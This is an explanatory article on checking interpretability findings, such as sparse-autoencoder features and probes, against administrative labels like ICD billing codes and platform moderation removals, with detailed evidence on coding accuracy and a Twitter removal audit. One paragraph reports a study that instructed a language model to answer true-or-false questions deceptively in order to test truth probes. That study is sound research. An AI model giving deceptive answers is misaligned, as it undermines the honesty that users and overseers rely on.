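# Checking interpretability findings against billing codes, moderation decisions and other administrative labels

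## Features, labels and what a match between them shows

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers routinely check their findings by comparing part of a network's internal activity with existing labels for the data. If the activity rises on cases that carry a label, they conclude that it represents whatever the label names. Many of these labels come from organisations that created them for other purposes. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes to bill insurers, and social media platforms record which posts they removed under their rules. How far the researchers' conclusion holds depends on what the label records and what kinds of errors it contains.

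Suppose a researcher is studying a model trained on hospital records. The researcher finds one internal signal, among thousands, that is strong for many patients with a billing code for sepsis and weak for most other patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The researcher names the signal "sepsis".

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, decomposed FlatASCEND, a small model that receives a patient's history as a sequence of tokens, one for each lab result, drug or diagnosis. Sepsis has its own token. One signal they describe responds mainly to high white-cell counts, and also to antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They called it "leukocytosis with antibiotic use", which describes only what the tokens record. Someone working down a list of diagnosis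 codes could easily have called it "sepsis", which would have been a much stronger claim.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

A feature is a unit or direction inside a model that someone proposes as representing one concept. At each point in its computation, a network holds a list of numbers called activations, which has 384 entries in FlatASCEND. A unit is one entry in this list, while a direction is a set of weights, one for each entry. The weighted sum of the entries is the feature's strength at that point.

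A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds such directions without any labels. It is a small network in two halves. The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Sainsbury and colleagues expanded the 384 activations into 3,072 features and let 16 be active at a time. Training uses no sepsis labels. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the records on which it is strongest. A name can make a feature seem more fixed than it is. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the SAE from three different random starting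 points, only 21% of the features in the layer they examined most closely recurred.

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property, collects labeled examples, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this strategy as finding components for given roles, and starting from SAE features as finding roles for given components. Researchers use the label both to train a probe and to score it. For an SAE feature, they need the label only for scoring, but if they search 3,072 features for the best match to a code, they have also used the code to choose the feature.

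Researchers use outside labels because the network has none of its own. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses.

### Scoring a feature against a label

A feature has a value at every event in a patient's record, so the researcher first reduces these values to one number per patient. Sainsbury and colleagues averaged over all events, while Kantamneni and colleagues, who worked with text, used the value at the last token. The researcher then sets a threshold, treats the feature as on above it and off below it, and sorts the patients into a two-by-two table. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 hospital stays.

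| | Sepsis code | No sepsis code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Feature off | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The feature and the code agree on 940 stays, only 40 more than the 900 they would agree on if the feature never came on. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of stays with the feature on that carry the code, 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of stays carrying the code that have the feature on, 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73$, and it is low whenever either is low.

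Medical statisticians call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value" (PPV). They also use specificity, the share of stays without the code on which the feature is off (860 of 900, or 96%), and negative predictive value (NPV), the share of stays with the feature off that lack the code (860 of 880, or 98%). The same four ratios can describe how well the code matches the patients' true condition.

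All of these figures depend on the threshold, unlike the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the feature has a higher value on a randomly chosen stay with the code than on a randomly chosen stay without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC also ignores how common the code is, which can make a feature for a rare condition look better than it is. If only 10 of the 1,000 stays had the code and the feature behaved as before within each group, it would be on for 8 stays with the code and 44 without it. Precision would drop to 15%, but AUC would not change.

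These calculations all use the code as the reference standard, meaning the researcher treats it as the right answer. The 40 stays in the upper right are therefore errors only relative to the code. If some of those patients had sepsis that nobody coded, the feature correctly flagged them, but their stays are still counted as errors. A score calculated against the code is called an apparent score, and it may be higher or lower than the true score, which depends on the patients' actual condition.

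### The patient, the record, the code and the model

The name "sepsis" covers four different things: the patient's state, which involves infection and failing organs; the notes, measurements and drug orders that staff recorded; the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) code that someone then assigned; and whatever the model represents in its activations.

Any of these can differ from the next. A doctor can treat a patient for sepsis but write "pneumonia, low blood pressure", which may leave the coder without grounds for a sepsis code. Much can also be missing from the written record. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of models for abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and lab results, and picked out the features that predicted later disease. Radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of the predictive features found in the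 images.

FlatASCEND receives diagnoses as tokens, so a feature may respond only to the sepsis token. Such a feature would match the sepsis code almost perfectly but carry no other information about the patient. Features that respond to a single type of token are common near the input, making up 45.7% of the first layer on one dataset. Deeper in the network, features responded to about 30 token types on average, so a "sepsis" feature there could respond to a mixture of lab results, drugs and codes that can't be determined from its score. A patient can also score high for a code they don't have. *xMICD* (2026) describes patients by how close their diagnoses lie to other codes, and cardiac arrest, respiratory failure or a severe infection is enough to give a patient a high score for Z66, the code for a do-not-resuscitate order.

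### Administrative labels

An administrative label is a record that someone made to run an organisation and that researchers later reuse as if it were a fact. Examples include a diagnosis code and a platform's record that it removed a post for hate speech. The target condition is the fact that the researcher cares about, such as whether a patient has sepsis or a post is hateful.

Sometimes an administrative label records the fact a researcher wants to know. One of the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled labels headlines by whether they ran on the front page. An editor decides that, so an accurate record of the decision is enough to label the headline correctly. A sepsis code similarly shows what the hospital coded, but it does not establish whether the patient had sepsis.

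Annotators who label data for research work from the researcher's definition. Their labels can also be wrong, but two annotators can label the same cases, and their disagreements give some idea of the error. A medical coder instead decides which codes the documentation supports, and a moderator decides whether a post breaks the platform's rules. Either can decide correctly and still produce a label that is wrong as an answer to the researcher's question.

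Errors in administrative labels tend to follow payment rules, local habits and the time that staff have, so they are concentrated in particular institutions and kinds of case. Typing errors, by contrast, affect any case with about the same probability. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated errors of this random sort by flipping the labels of a random share of their training examples, up to half. A model that learns from administrative records can pick up the patterns in their errors, so those errors may raise a feature's score as well as lower it.

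Researchers use these labels anyway because they are plentiful, cheap and already attached to the data. Holland and colleagues tested 4,285 features against 141 later diseases, or 604,185 pairs, and then retested the promising pairs on patients from other sites. ICD codes gave them outcome labels in a common form across those institutions. The team considers manual annotation of candidate disease markers infeasible at population scale, and reviewing charts for 141 diseases would probably have been impractical too. They also warn that undercoding, miscoding, delayed entry and local differences in coding practice may affect the codes.

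### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The researcher with the "sepsis" feature could be claiming that the feature predicts the code, that it detects the disease, or that the model uses the concept of the disease.

The two-by-two table is enough to show that the feature predicts the code, provided that the researcher fills it with patients who weren't used to find the feature. This may be all that someone building billing software needs. Mistakes in the code don't undermine the claim, because the code itself is what the feature is meant to predict.

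To show that the feature detects the disease, the researcher needs a reference standard that does not come from billing, such as a chart review by doctors. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models of intensive-care patients and used two checks that do not rely on billing codes. They tested whether the measurements their method singled out were severe by SOFA, a standard score of how badly each organ system is failing, and they asked four clinicians how plausible the learned concepts were. Neither check tests for sepsis, because organs fail for many reasons and a clinician who finds a concept plausible has not confirmed that a given patient had the condition.

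A feature that matches a diagnosis code does not necessarily match the disease. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a model trained on intensive-care and hospital records, uses the term "external validity" for the agreement between its features and ICD-based disease categories held out from the analysis. Holding the categories out gives the agreement some value, but they still depend on the hospital's coding. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the general point that a mechanism found in a model is first of all a source of hypotheses about the world, and that testing those hypotheses takes independent evidence.

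A probe can also succeed by detecting a property correlated with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the activations identify the individual word, from which the category follows. A sepsis probe could similarly succeed by detecting orders for antibiotics.

Showing that the model uses the disease concept requires an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that observation establishes associations between internal components and behaviour, but that a claim about a component's effect requires changing the component. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A high score against any label is evidence only for the first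 of these conditions.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

A network can carry information that none of its later steps draw on. A probe will find that information all the same, because the probe has its own weights and needs only that the information be there. Researchers call such information decodable. To find out whether the model uses it, they can delete the probe's direction $w$ from the activations,

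$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

let the computation continue, and see whether the output changes. If the output suffers, the model was probably relying on something in that direction. If nothing happens, the result is harder to read, since, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold the same information in a second place.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that line up with a truth probe also influence a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked its SAE features by how closely each lined up with an existing truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements,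 depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. Part of that contrast comes from the selection, because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the small overlap between the lists is the more reliable finding.

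The layers where a probe can read a feature are not always the layers where that feature affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch in a vision model that counts objects. Swapping the middle layers' object tokens between images flipped predictions, but probes recovered little of the count from those layers. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but swapping the tokens no longer affected the prediction.

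So even a sepsis label with no coding errors would leave open whether the model uses what the probe found. Studies of clinical models have so far done little to answer this. Sainsbury and colleagues removed or weakened features tied to high INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, to see whether the model's simulated response to the anticoagulant warfarin would weaken. The effect was larger than the average for random features in three of four set-ups, but it was not clearly outside the random range in any of the four.

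If removing the "sepsis" feature lowered the model's predicted risk of death, the model would be using that feature. But the feature might follow how staff documented or processed a case instead of the illness, and the prediction would fall just the same. Showing that the model uses the concept of sepsis therefore requires both an intervention and independent evidence that the feature follows sepsis.

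## How a diagnosis becomes a billing code, and how often the code is right

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. The ICD sorts conditions into chapters, such as infections, cancers and diseases of the circulatory system, and gives each condition a short code. In the tenth revision, ICD-10, the usual codes for sepsis begin with A40 or A41. Many countries use their own modified versions, and the available codes change over time. For example, US hospitals had no explicit codes for severe sepsis and septic shock until 2002, according to *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*.

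Before a code can reach a research dataset, a doctor has to recognise the condition and write it down, and a coder has to read the note, pick a code and find room for it on a form. Each step can introduce a different kind of error.

### From the bedside to the claim

Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes to a US hospital with a urinary infection, confusion and low blood pressure. Her doctor has to judge whether she has sepsis, meaning that the infection is damaging her organs, and no single test is definitive. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues note in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (2017) that doctors underrecognise sepsis and vary widely in how they apply its definitions. If her doctor misses it, the hospital's billing claim will probably lack the sepsis code, because nobody later in the process examines her.

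If the doctor recognises sepsis, the code then depends on how the doctor words the note. Some doctors write "urosepsis", which may mean sepsis from a urinary infection or only the infection. US coding rules assign no code to that word, so the coder has to ask the doctor what it meant.

Vague conditions are generally harder to code accurately. *ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction* (Evans and Quan, 2006) compared codes with charts for 193 heart-attack patients in Alberta. The codes captured from 7.1% to 100% of cases, depending on the accompanying condition. They captured fluid in the lungs and irregular heart rhythms poorly, probably because these are ambiguous or are symptoms of something else, whereas doctors document cancer well. When staff coded the same charts again in the older ICD-9, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that much of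 the error was already in the notes.

Coders usually finish assigning codes after the patient has left. Under US rules, they must rely on the doctor's diagnosis and may not infer sepsis from a high lactate level and a falling platelet count. If the doctor has written "sepsis", the coder can assign the code without checking whether the lab results support it. If an inpatient is discharged with "probable" or "suspected" sepsis, the coder must code it as if the doctor had confirmed it, but for outpatient visits the coder must leave it out. So an inpatient who never had sepsis can receive the code without any mistake by the coder.

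Burles, Innes and colleagues (2017), in *Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data*, compared codes with doctors' notes for 1,453 patients coded as having a pulmonary embolism (PE), a blood clot in the lungs, at four Canadian emergency departments. The code was wrong for 257 of them. For 193 of those, the doctor had written something like "rule out PE" or "query PE" and the tests had then come back negative. Coders did not treat this wording consistently. They gave another 404 patients with a similar "query" diagnosis codes for chest pain or breathlessness instead. The researchers suspect that shift changes contribute to the wrong codes, because a second doctor who receives the test results may not correct the first doctor's tentative diagnosis.

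The form also limits how many diagnoses can be recorded. In Japan, attending physicians do the coding, and the payment record has room for at most four other conditions that the patient had on arrival. *Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and laboratory data in Japanese administrative data* (Yamana, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 315 charts for a standard list of serious and chronic diseases. Among patients with all four spaces filled, 51.9% had at least one of these diseases missing from their codes, compared with 34.9% of the others. Lack of space probably explains some of that difference. But patients with full lists were also more likely to have a code that the chart did not support (27.4% compared with 11.5%), which lack of space cannot explain. They may have been sicker and so had more diagnoses that could be miscoded.

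A study of three Swiss hospitals found a similar pattern and has a similar weakness. In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time after the introduction of ICD-10*, Januel, Luthi and colleagues (2011) counted an average of 5.0 diagnoses per stay at the hospital that allowed up to 30, and 3.3 at the two that allowed up to 10. With an average that low, most patients at those two hospitals can't have reached the limit, so other differences between the hospitals must have mattered too.

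### What the codes pay for

The hospital sends the finished list to the insurer as a claim. For most inpatient stays, US insurers pay a set amount based on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG), which software assigns using the main diagnosis, the procedures and the other conditions on the list. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents a large group of US health insurers, explains in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that secondary diagnoses can move a stay into a better-paid tier. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of a stroke patient whose record also lists kidney disease.

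For the woman with the urinary infection, a main diagnosis of sepsis would normally bring the hospital more money than one of urinary infection. If her record could support either, the hospital has a financial reason to prefer sepsis. Upcoding means choosing a code for a more serious or better-paid condition than the record supports. Undercoding means leaving out or understating a condition that the patient has.

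Risk adjustment rewards a different set of codes. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run publicly funded health plans for older and disabled Americans. The government pays the insurer for each member, and pays more for members whose diagnosis codes predict higher costs. The insurer therefore gains each year that clinicians record a long-term condition such as diabetes with complications. A hospital treating one of these members for a broken hip may have little reason to list the diabetes, so the same patient can have different codes depending on who is paying and how.

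Payment rules also affect what staff leave out. When Yamana and colleagues checked procedures as well as diagnoses, the Japanese payment records included every CT scan that the reviewers found in the charts. But pulse oximetry, which measures blood oxygen with a clip on the finger, appeared in the charts of 209 patients on the day of admission and in the payment records of only 47. Hospitals could charge for it only when a severely ill patient was under continuous monitoring. If a model were trained on those records, oximetry would appear in the training data mostly for patients whose hospitals could charge for it.

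The last problem is that a coder lists the diagnoses after the stay, and the list may not show when each one began. Of the sepsis cases that Rhee and colleagues identified, 13% began on or after the third day in hospital. A dataset that dates every code to admission would date these cases too early, unless it kept the marker for conditions present on arrival. Rhee and colleagues also warn that codes for infection and organ failure on the same claim do not show that the two happened together.

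### How often codes match the charts

The broadest evidence comes from Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, who collected 280 studies that compared diagnosis codes with another source, most often a review of medical charts. They report interquartile ranges, which cover the middle half of the results:

| Measure | Middle half of results |
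|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44.0–91.4% |
| Specificity | 90.0–99.6% |
| PPV | 59.4–91.1% |
| NPV | 90.0–99.5% |

Patients without a condition rarely receive its code, but the code is often missing for patients who have the condition. Sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition who receive its code, depends heavily on the condition. The middle half of the sensitivity results ranged from 70.4 to 99.9% for cancers, from 29.0 to 82.5% for infectious diseases, and from 18.4 to 93.6% for hormonal, nutritional and metabolic diseases, although only seven studies covered that last group.

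These ranges are a rough guide at best. Campbell and colleagues judged 125 of the 280 studies to be at high risk of bias in the reference standard. All but two studies came from high-income countries. The data were most plentiful for 2005 to 2013, so the ranges are weak evidence about hospitals that have since adopted AI coding tools.

For sepsis the results are worse and more scattered. Jolley, Sawka and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, found 12 studies that tested 38 definitions built from more than 130 codes. Sensitivity ranged from 5.9 to 82.3%, with a median of 42.4%, and PPV ranged from 5.6 to 100%, with a median of 50%. Part of this spread arises because the studies checked the codes against different sources. The lowest sensitivity came from a Danish study that used a register of bloodstream infections, and the highest came from a chart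 review of American surgical patients.

Two definitions that could both be described as "ICD codes for sepsis" can perform very differently on the same patients. In a study by Iwashyna and colleagues that Jolley and colleagues include, reviewers read 111 charts and tested three definitions on them. The explicit codes for severe sepsis and septic shock had a sensitivity of 9.3% and a PPV of 100%. A broader definition, which also accepted any infection code paired with any organ-failure code, had a sensitivity of 50.3% and a PPV of 70.7%.

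Rhee and colleagues had physicians review 510 charts from five US hospitals without seeing the codes. The explicit codes had a sensitivity of 32.3%, meaning coders missed about two patients with sepsis for every one they caught, and a PPV of 75.2%. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* reports that 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019 had sepsis by record review and 1.0% by explicit codes, an even larger shortfall.

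Codes for pulmonary embolism look much more accurate, with a sensitivity of 91.1% and a PPV of 82.3% in the Canadian study. But Burles and colleagues checked scans only where the code and the doctor's written diagnosis disagreed, and they looked for missed cases by searching the written diagnoses for words such as "embolism". Neither step would have found a clot that the doctor had overlooked, so the figures mostly measure how closely coders followed the doctors' diagnoses.

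| Condition and setting | Sensitivity | PPV | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, Japan | 83.5% | 94.2% | Yamana and colleagues |
| Heart failure, Japan | 68.8% | 75.9% | Yamana and colleagues |
| Heart failure, Switzerland, 2003 | 26.3% | 83.4% | Januel and colleagues |
| Dementia, Japan | 37.5% | 100% | Yamana and colleagues |
| Pulmonary embolism, Canada | 91.1% | 82.3% | Burles and colleagues |
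| Sepsis, explicit codes, US | 32.3% | 75.2% | Rhee and colleagues |

The two heart-failure rows differ by more than 40 percentage points in sensitivity. Some of that gap may come from how long the reviewers spent on each chart, which was about 45 minutes for the Swiss reviewers and 10 to 15 for the Japanese. Reviewers who spend longer find more conditions, and each additional one that the coder left out lowers the codes' measured sensitivity.

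Codes for adverse events, meaning harm that patients suffer from their care, have often been found inaccurate. Connolly, Kirwan and Matthews (2024), in *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews*, counted 11 studies that found such codes accurate, 31 that found them inaccurate and 14 that fell in between. In 24 of these 56 studies, the researchers reviewed only charts that the codes had already flagged. Reviewing only those charts shows how many of the flagged events were real, but not how many events the coders left out.

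### Errors that change with the place and the year

Even if coders miss some cases of sepsis, a researcher can compare years as long as they miss them at random and at a steady rate. Rhee and colleagues tested this by applying one clinical definition to the electronic records of US hospitals from 2009 to 2014. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record showed a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left early) and a sign of organ failure at about the same time. By this definition, sepsis changed by 0.6% a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By explicit codes, it grew 10.3% a year, or about 63% over the whole period.

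Among patients who met the clinical definition, the share with an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%, so coders did catch more of the cases. But that increase, a little over a fifth, is too small to explain growth of 63%. On this rough calculation, much of the extra coding went to patients outside the clinical definition. Some probably had milder sepsis that the definition missed, and others may not have had sepsis at all.

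Patients with a sepsis code in 2009 were probably also sicker, as a group, than those with the same code in 2014. Deaths in hospital fell by 7.0% a year among patients with sepsis codes but by only 3.3% a year among patients who met the clinical definition. Rhee and colleagues attribute the difference to doctors and coders recognising less severe cases.

Lab results can drift in the same way. When the researchers also counted a high lactate level as a sign of organ failure, their clinical measure of sepsis rose by 3.5% a year. Doctors were ordering more lactate tests, so they found more abnormal results.

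Codes can also drift downwards. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared a clinical definition of sepsis with explicit codes across 13.5 million hospital episodes between 2009 and 2018. Sepsis rose by 2.8% a year under the clinical definition and fell by 4.0% a year under the codes. In a review of 500 episodes, all of them patients with infections, the four code-based definitions caught only 5 to 15% of the sepsis cases, and their AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. Ling and colleagues suggest that Hong Kong's lack of dedicated coding teams, poor training in coding, and public funding that does not depend on the codes may explain this. The contrast with the US fits the idea that payment drives coding, but doesn't prove it, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

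A new version of the ICD can also change the error rate. Switzerland introduced ICD-10 in 1998. Januel and colleagues found that median sensitivity across the 17 conditions in a standard index of serious illness rose from 36.5% in 1999 to 42.8% in 2003. Sensitivity for high blood pressure, which is not in that index, rose from 49.6% to 76.5%. They suggest that the gains reflect a learning curve, though two of the three hospitals also brought in professional coders during those years.

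### AI tools that write notes and suggest codes

Hospitals have recently begun to automate two steps in this process. An AI scribe drafts the doctor's note from a recording of the visit, and a coding tool searches the record and suggests diagnoses to bill. Both can change which conditions appear on the claim even if the patients are no different.

*AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 in revenue per provider each month. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) estimates that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024 in plans covering some 62 million people, and attributes about a fifth of the increase to more intensive coding without more care. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) covers a later BCBSA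 analysis that links hospitals' growing use of AI for coding to more stays classified as medically complex.

Insurers pay these bills, so they have an interest in calling the extra codes unjustified. The American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Companies that make the tools blame the billing system, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, argues that the tools often find conditions that were already in the record but that staff had coded inconsistently. Even BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, acknowledged that "there may be an element of correct coding there".

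The dispute is over whether the new codes are true or false positives, which billing totals cannot show. Anemia after childbirth is the most closely examined case. BCBSA found that codes for it rose fastest at hospitals without a matching rise in treatment, and that many patients with the code never received interventions such as transfusions. This suggests that some of the codes are false positives, but a patient can have mild anemia and not need a transfusion.

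Fortune (2026) reports an audit finding that fewer than 20% of the coded cases met the clinical criteria at the hospital system where use of the code rose most steeply. A PPV that low would make the code nearly useless as a label there. The PPV is probably much higher at a typical hospital, since this system had the steepest rise.

A chart review at the same hospital before and after it adopted a tool would show how much sensitivity had risen and PPV had fallen. Without such a review, a researcher whose data span the adoption should expect the label to mean something different before and after the change. For models that read clinical notes, scribe software changes the input as well as the label.

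### Where codes are good enough

High specificity, the usual defence of diagnosis codes, doesn't show that a code catches most cases or that most of its uses are correct. The explicit sepsis codes in Hong Kong had a specificity of 99% but a sensitivity of 5%, and a code that nobody used would have a specificity of 100%. A code's PPV also falls when the condition is rare, just as a feature's precision does. If 2% of patients have a condition and its code has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, about 12 of every 1,000 patients will have a correct code and 20 a false one.

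Some codes are fairly accurate, including the Japanese codes for cancer. When Yamana and colleagues looked only at the main diagnosis, the codes for all the diseases they studied had a combined sensitivity of 78.9% and a PPV of 88.2%. Researchers can use codes like these to assemble a large group of patients who mostly have the disease, and often to compare how such patients fare.

A code can also supply reliable positive examples for a comparison but poor negative ones. In the 111 charts that Iwashyna and colleagues reviewed, every patient with an explicit sepsis code had severe sepsis, but the patients without one included more than 90% of the severe sepsis cases.

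### Questions to ask before using a code as a label

Campbell and colleagues advise researchers to consult or carry out a validation study of the specific condition before relying on its code. These questions help researchers judge whether an existing study applies and decide what to look for if there is none.

1. Who chose the code, and what did they work from? A physician filling in a form, a coder reading a discharge note and a tool scanning the whole record will make different mistakes. Find out how they had to treat "suspected" diagnoses and whether the dataset marks them.

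2. Who earns more when the code is present? If the answer differs between patients in the dataset, for instance because they have different insurers, compare how often the code appears in each group among patients with similar test results.

3. Which codes count as the condition, and in which position on the list? Campbell and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different definitions, such as the main diagnosis only and then any diagnosis.

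4. How many diagnoses did the form allow, and how many patients reached the limit? For those patients, a missing code is weak evidence that the condition was absent.

5. Has anyone compared this code with charts from similar hospitals and years? Check whether they also reviewed charts without the code, since otherwise they could not measure sensitivity.

6. Did the ICD version, the payment rules, the coding staff or the software change while the data were accumulating? Plot the share of patients with the code by year and by hospital. A jump with no matching change in lab results or treatment points to a change in recording.

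7. What does the date on the code refer to? It may be the start of the illness, the admission, the discharge or the claim. If a model receives codes as part of its input, a wrong date can give it the diagnosis before any doctor had made it.

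## Moderation decisions and other official records as labels

A researcher testing a possible "hate speech" feature in a language model needs posts already labeled as hateful or harmless. Datasets use the words "toxic" and "hateful" for three different kinds of label: a platform's decision to remove a post, a score from a commercial moderation service, and a rating by paid annotators.

Suppose a woman writes that a stranger on the bus called her a slur, and she spells the slur out. A moderator may never look at the post. If one does, the platform's rules may allow people to quote slurs in order to condemn them. A moderation service, software that websites use to score text, may give the post a high score because of the word. Three paid readers would probably call the post harmless if asked about attacks on a group, but they might mark it if asked about offensive language.

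| Label | Who decides | By what rule | How it can be wrong about hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The platform's moderators and software, or the user who deletes a post | The platform's policy at the time | Nobody reviewed the post, or it disappeared for another reason |
| Service score | A trained classifier, and whoever sets the threshold | Whatever definition the training labels followed | The classifier reacts to certain words and misses hate that avoids them |
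| Annotators' rating | Paid readers, usually by majority vote | The researcher's instructions | Readers misjudge a dialect, lack context or interpret the instructions differently |

Platforms rewrite their rules. Karg's *Would it stay up?* collects 29 versions of the rules that nine platforms applied to hateful posts between 2022 and 2026, counting only changes in what the rules prohibit or allow. A set of removals that spans several years may therefore mix several definitions of a hateful post. Some platforms, including X and TikTok, can also limit how far a post spreads or attach a label to it instead of removing it, so a post that moderators judged hateful may still be online.

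### An audit of removals on Twitter

Measuring how often removals coincide with hate requires judging a large random sample of posts and then checking which ones disappear. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did this for Twitter, now X, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They started with a snapshot of all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, captured about ten minutes after posting. They drew 45,000 original tweets from it for each of eight languages and four countries, or 540,000 in all. Two thirds of each sample was random, and the rest was weighted towards tweets that had quickly drawn likes and replies.

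Three native speakers read each tweet and labelled it hateful, offensive or neutral. The researchers followed Twitter's own policy and defined a tweet as hateful if it attacked or incited violence against a group defined by something like race, religion or sexual orientation. Insults and swearing without such a target counted as offensive, which the hate policy allowed. The majority vote set the label, and the first author checked every tweet that even one annotator had called hateful. Five months later, the team queried Twitter's systems to see which tweets still existed. They counted a tweet as removed if Twitter had suspended the account or someone had deleted the tweet.

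The random samples for the eight languages contained 706 hateful tweets among 240,000. Of those 706, 144 (20.4%) were gone. After adjusting for language and a few traits of the tweets, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone than other tweets (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6). This implies that about 18% of comparable tweets that were not hateful were also gone.

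| Type of tweet | Gone after five months |
|---|---|
| Not hateful (estimated from the adjusted gap) | about 18% |
| Hateful | 20.4% (144 of 706) |
| Adult content | 50.0% (635 of 1,269) |
| Scams | 56.5% (83 of 147) |

The figures for scams and adult content come from the third of the random tweets that annotators also checked for those categories.

About 43,000 harmless or merely offensive tweets (18%) had disappeared, along with the 144 hateful ones. A researcher who labeled every missing tweet "hateful" would be right about once in 300 times, compared with once in 340 for tweets picked at random. Even a feature that detected hate perfectly would score close to chance against this label. Removal is a better sign of a scam, but scams are so rare that they would make up only about 6 in every 1,000 missing tweets.

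The data on suspended accounts support the same conclusion without relying on an estimated rate. Twitter had suspended 8.40% of the users with a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.18% of the others. Of the 17,638 suspended users, 59 (0.33%) had a hateful tweet in the sample, the same share as among all users.

Some of the harmless tweets probably disappeared because Twitter suspended the users who posted them for other tweets, such as scams. Tonneau and colleagues took a group of users whose sampled tweet was neutral and looked up their other tweets from the same day. Scams made up an average of 23.2% of these other tweets for users Twitter later suspended, compared with 0.2% for users it did not suspend.

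After the researchers controlled for users' other tweets and account traits, the odds of suspension were about 1.7 times as high for users with a hateful tweet as for users with a neutral one. For scams and adult content, the odds were about 4.6 times as high.

### Deletions, disagreement and other doubts about the audit

Twitter's data did not distinguish tweets that the company removed from tweets that their authors deleted. Of the 144 missing hateful tweets, 61 disappeared when Twitter suspended the accounts that posted them, and the other 83 could have been removed by Twitter or deleted by their authors. Twitter is therefore known to have acted on only 8.6% of the hateful tweets, and it removed at most 20.4% after they were collected.

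In a smaller check, the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 225 antisemitic tweets to Twitter. Twitter removed 11, users presumably deleted another 48, and 166 stayed up. Counting every missing tweet as a removal would have overstated Twitter's response about fivefold.

The annotators may also have been wrong about some tweets. Their agreement on the three categories had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is more useful here than the plain rate of agreement, which is high whenever a category is rare. For example, annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages because nearly all the tweets they agreed on were obviously not scams.

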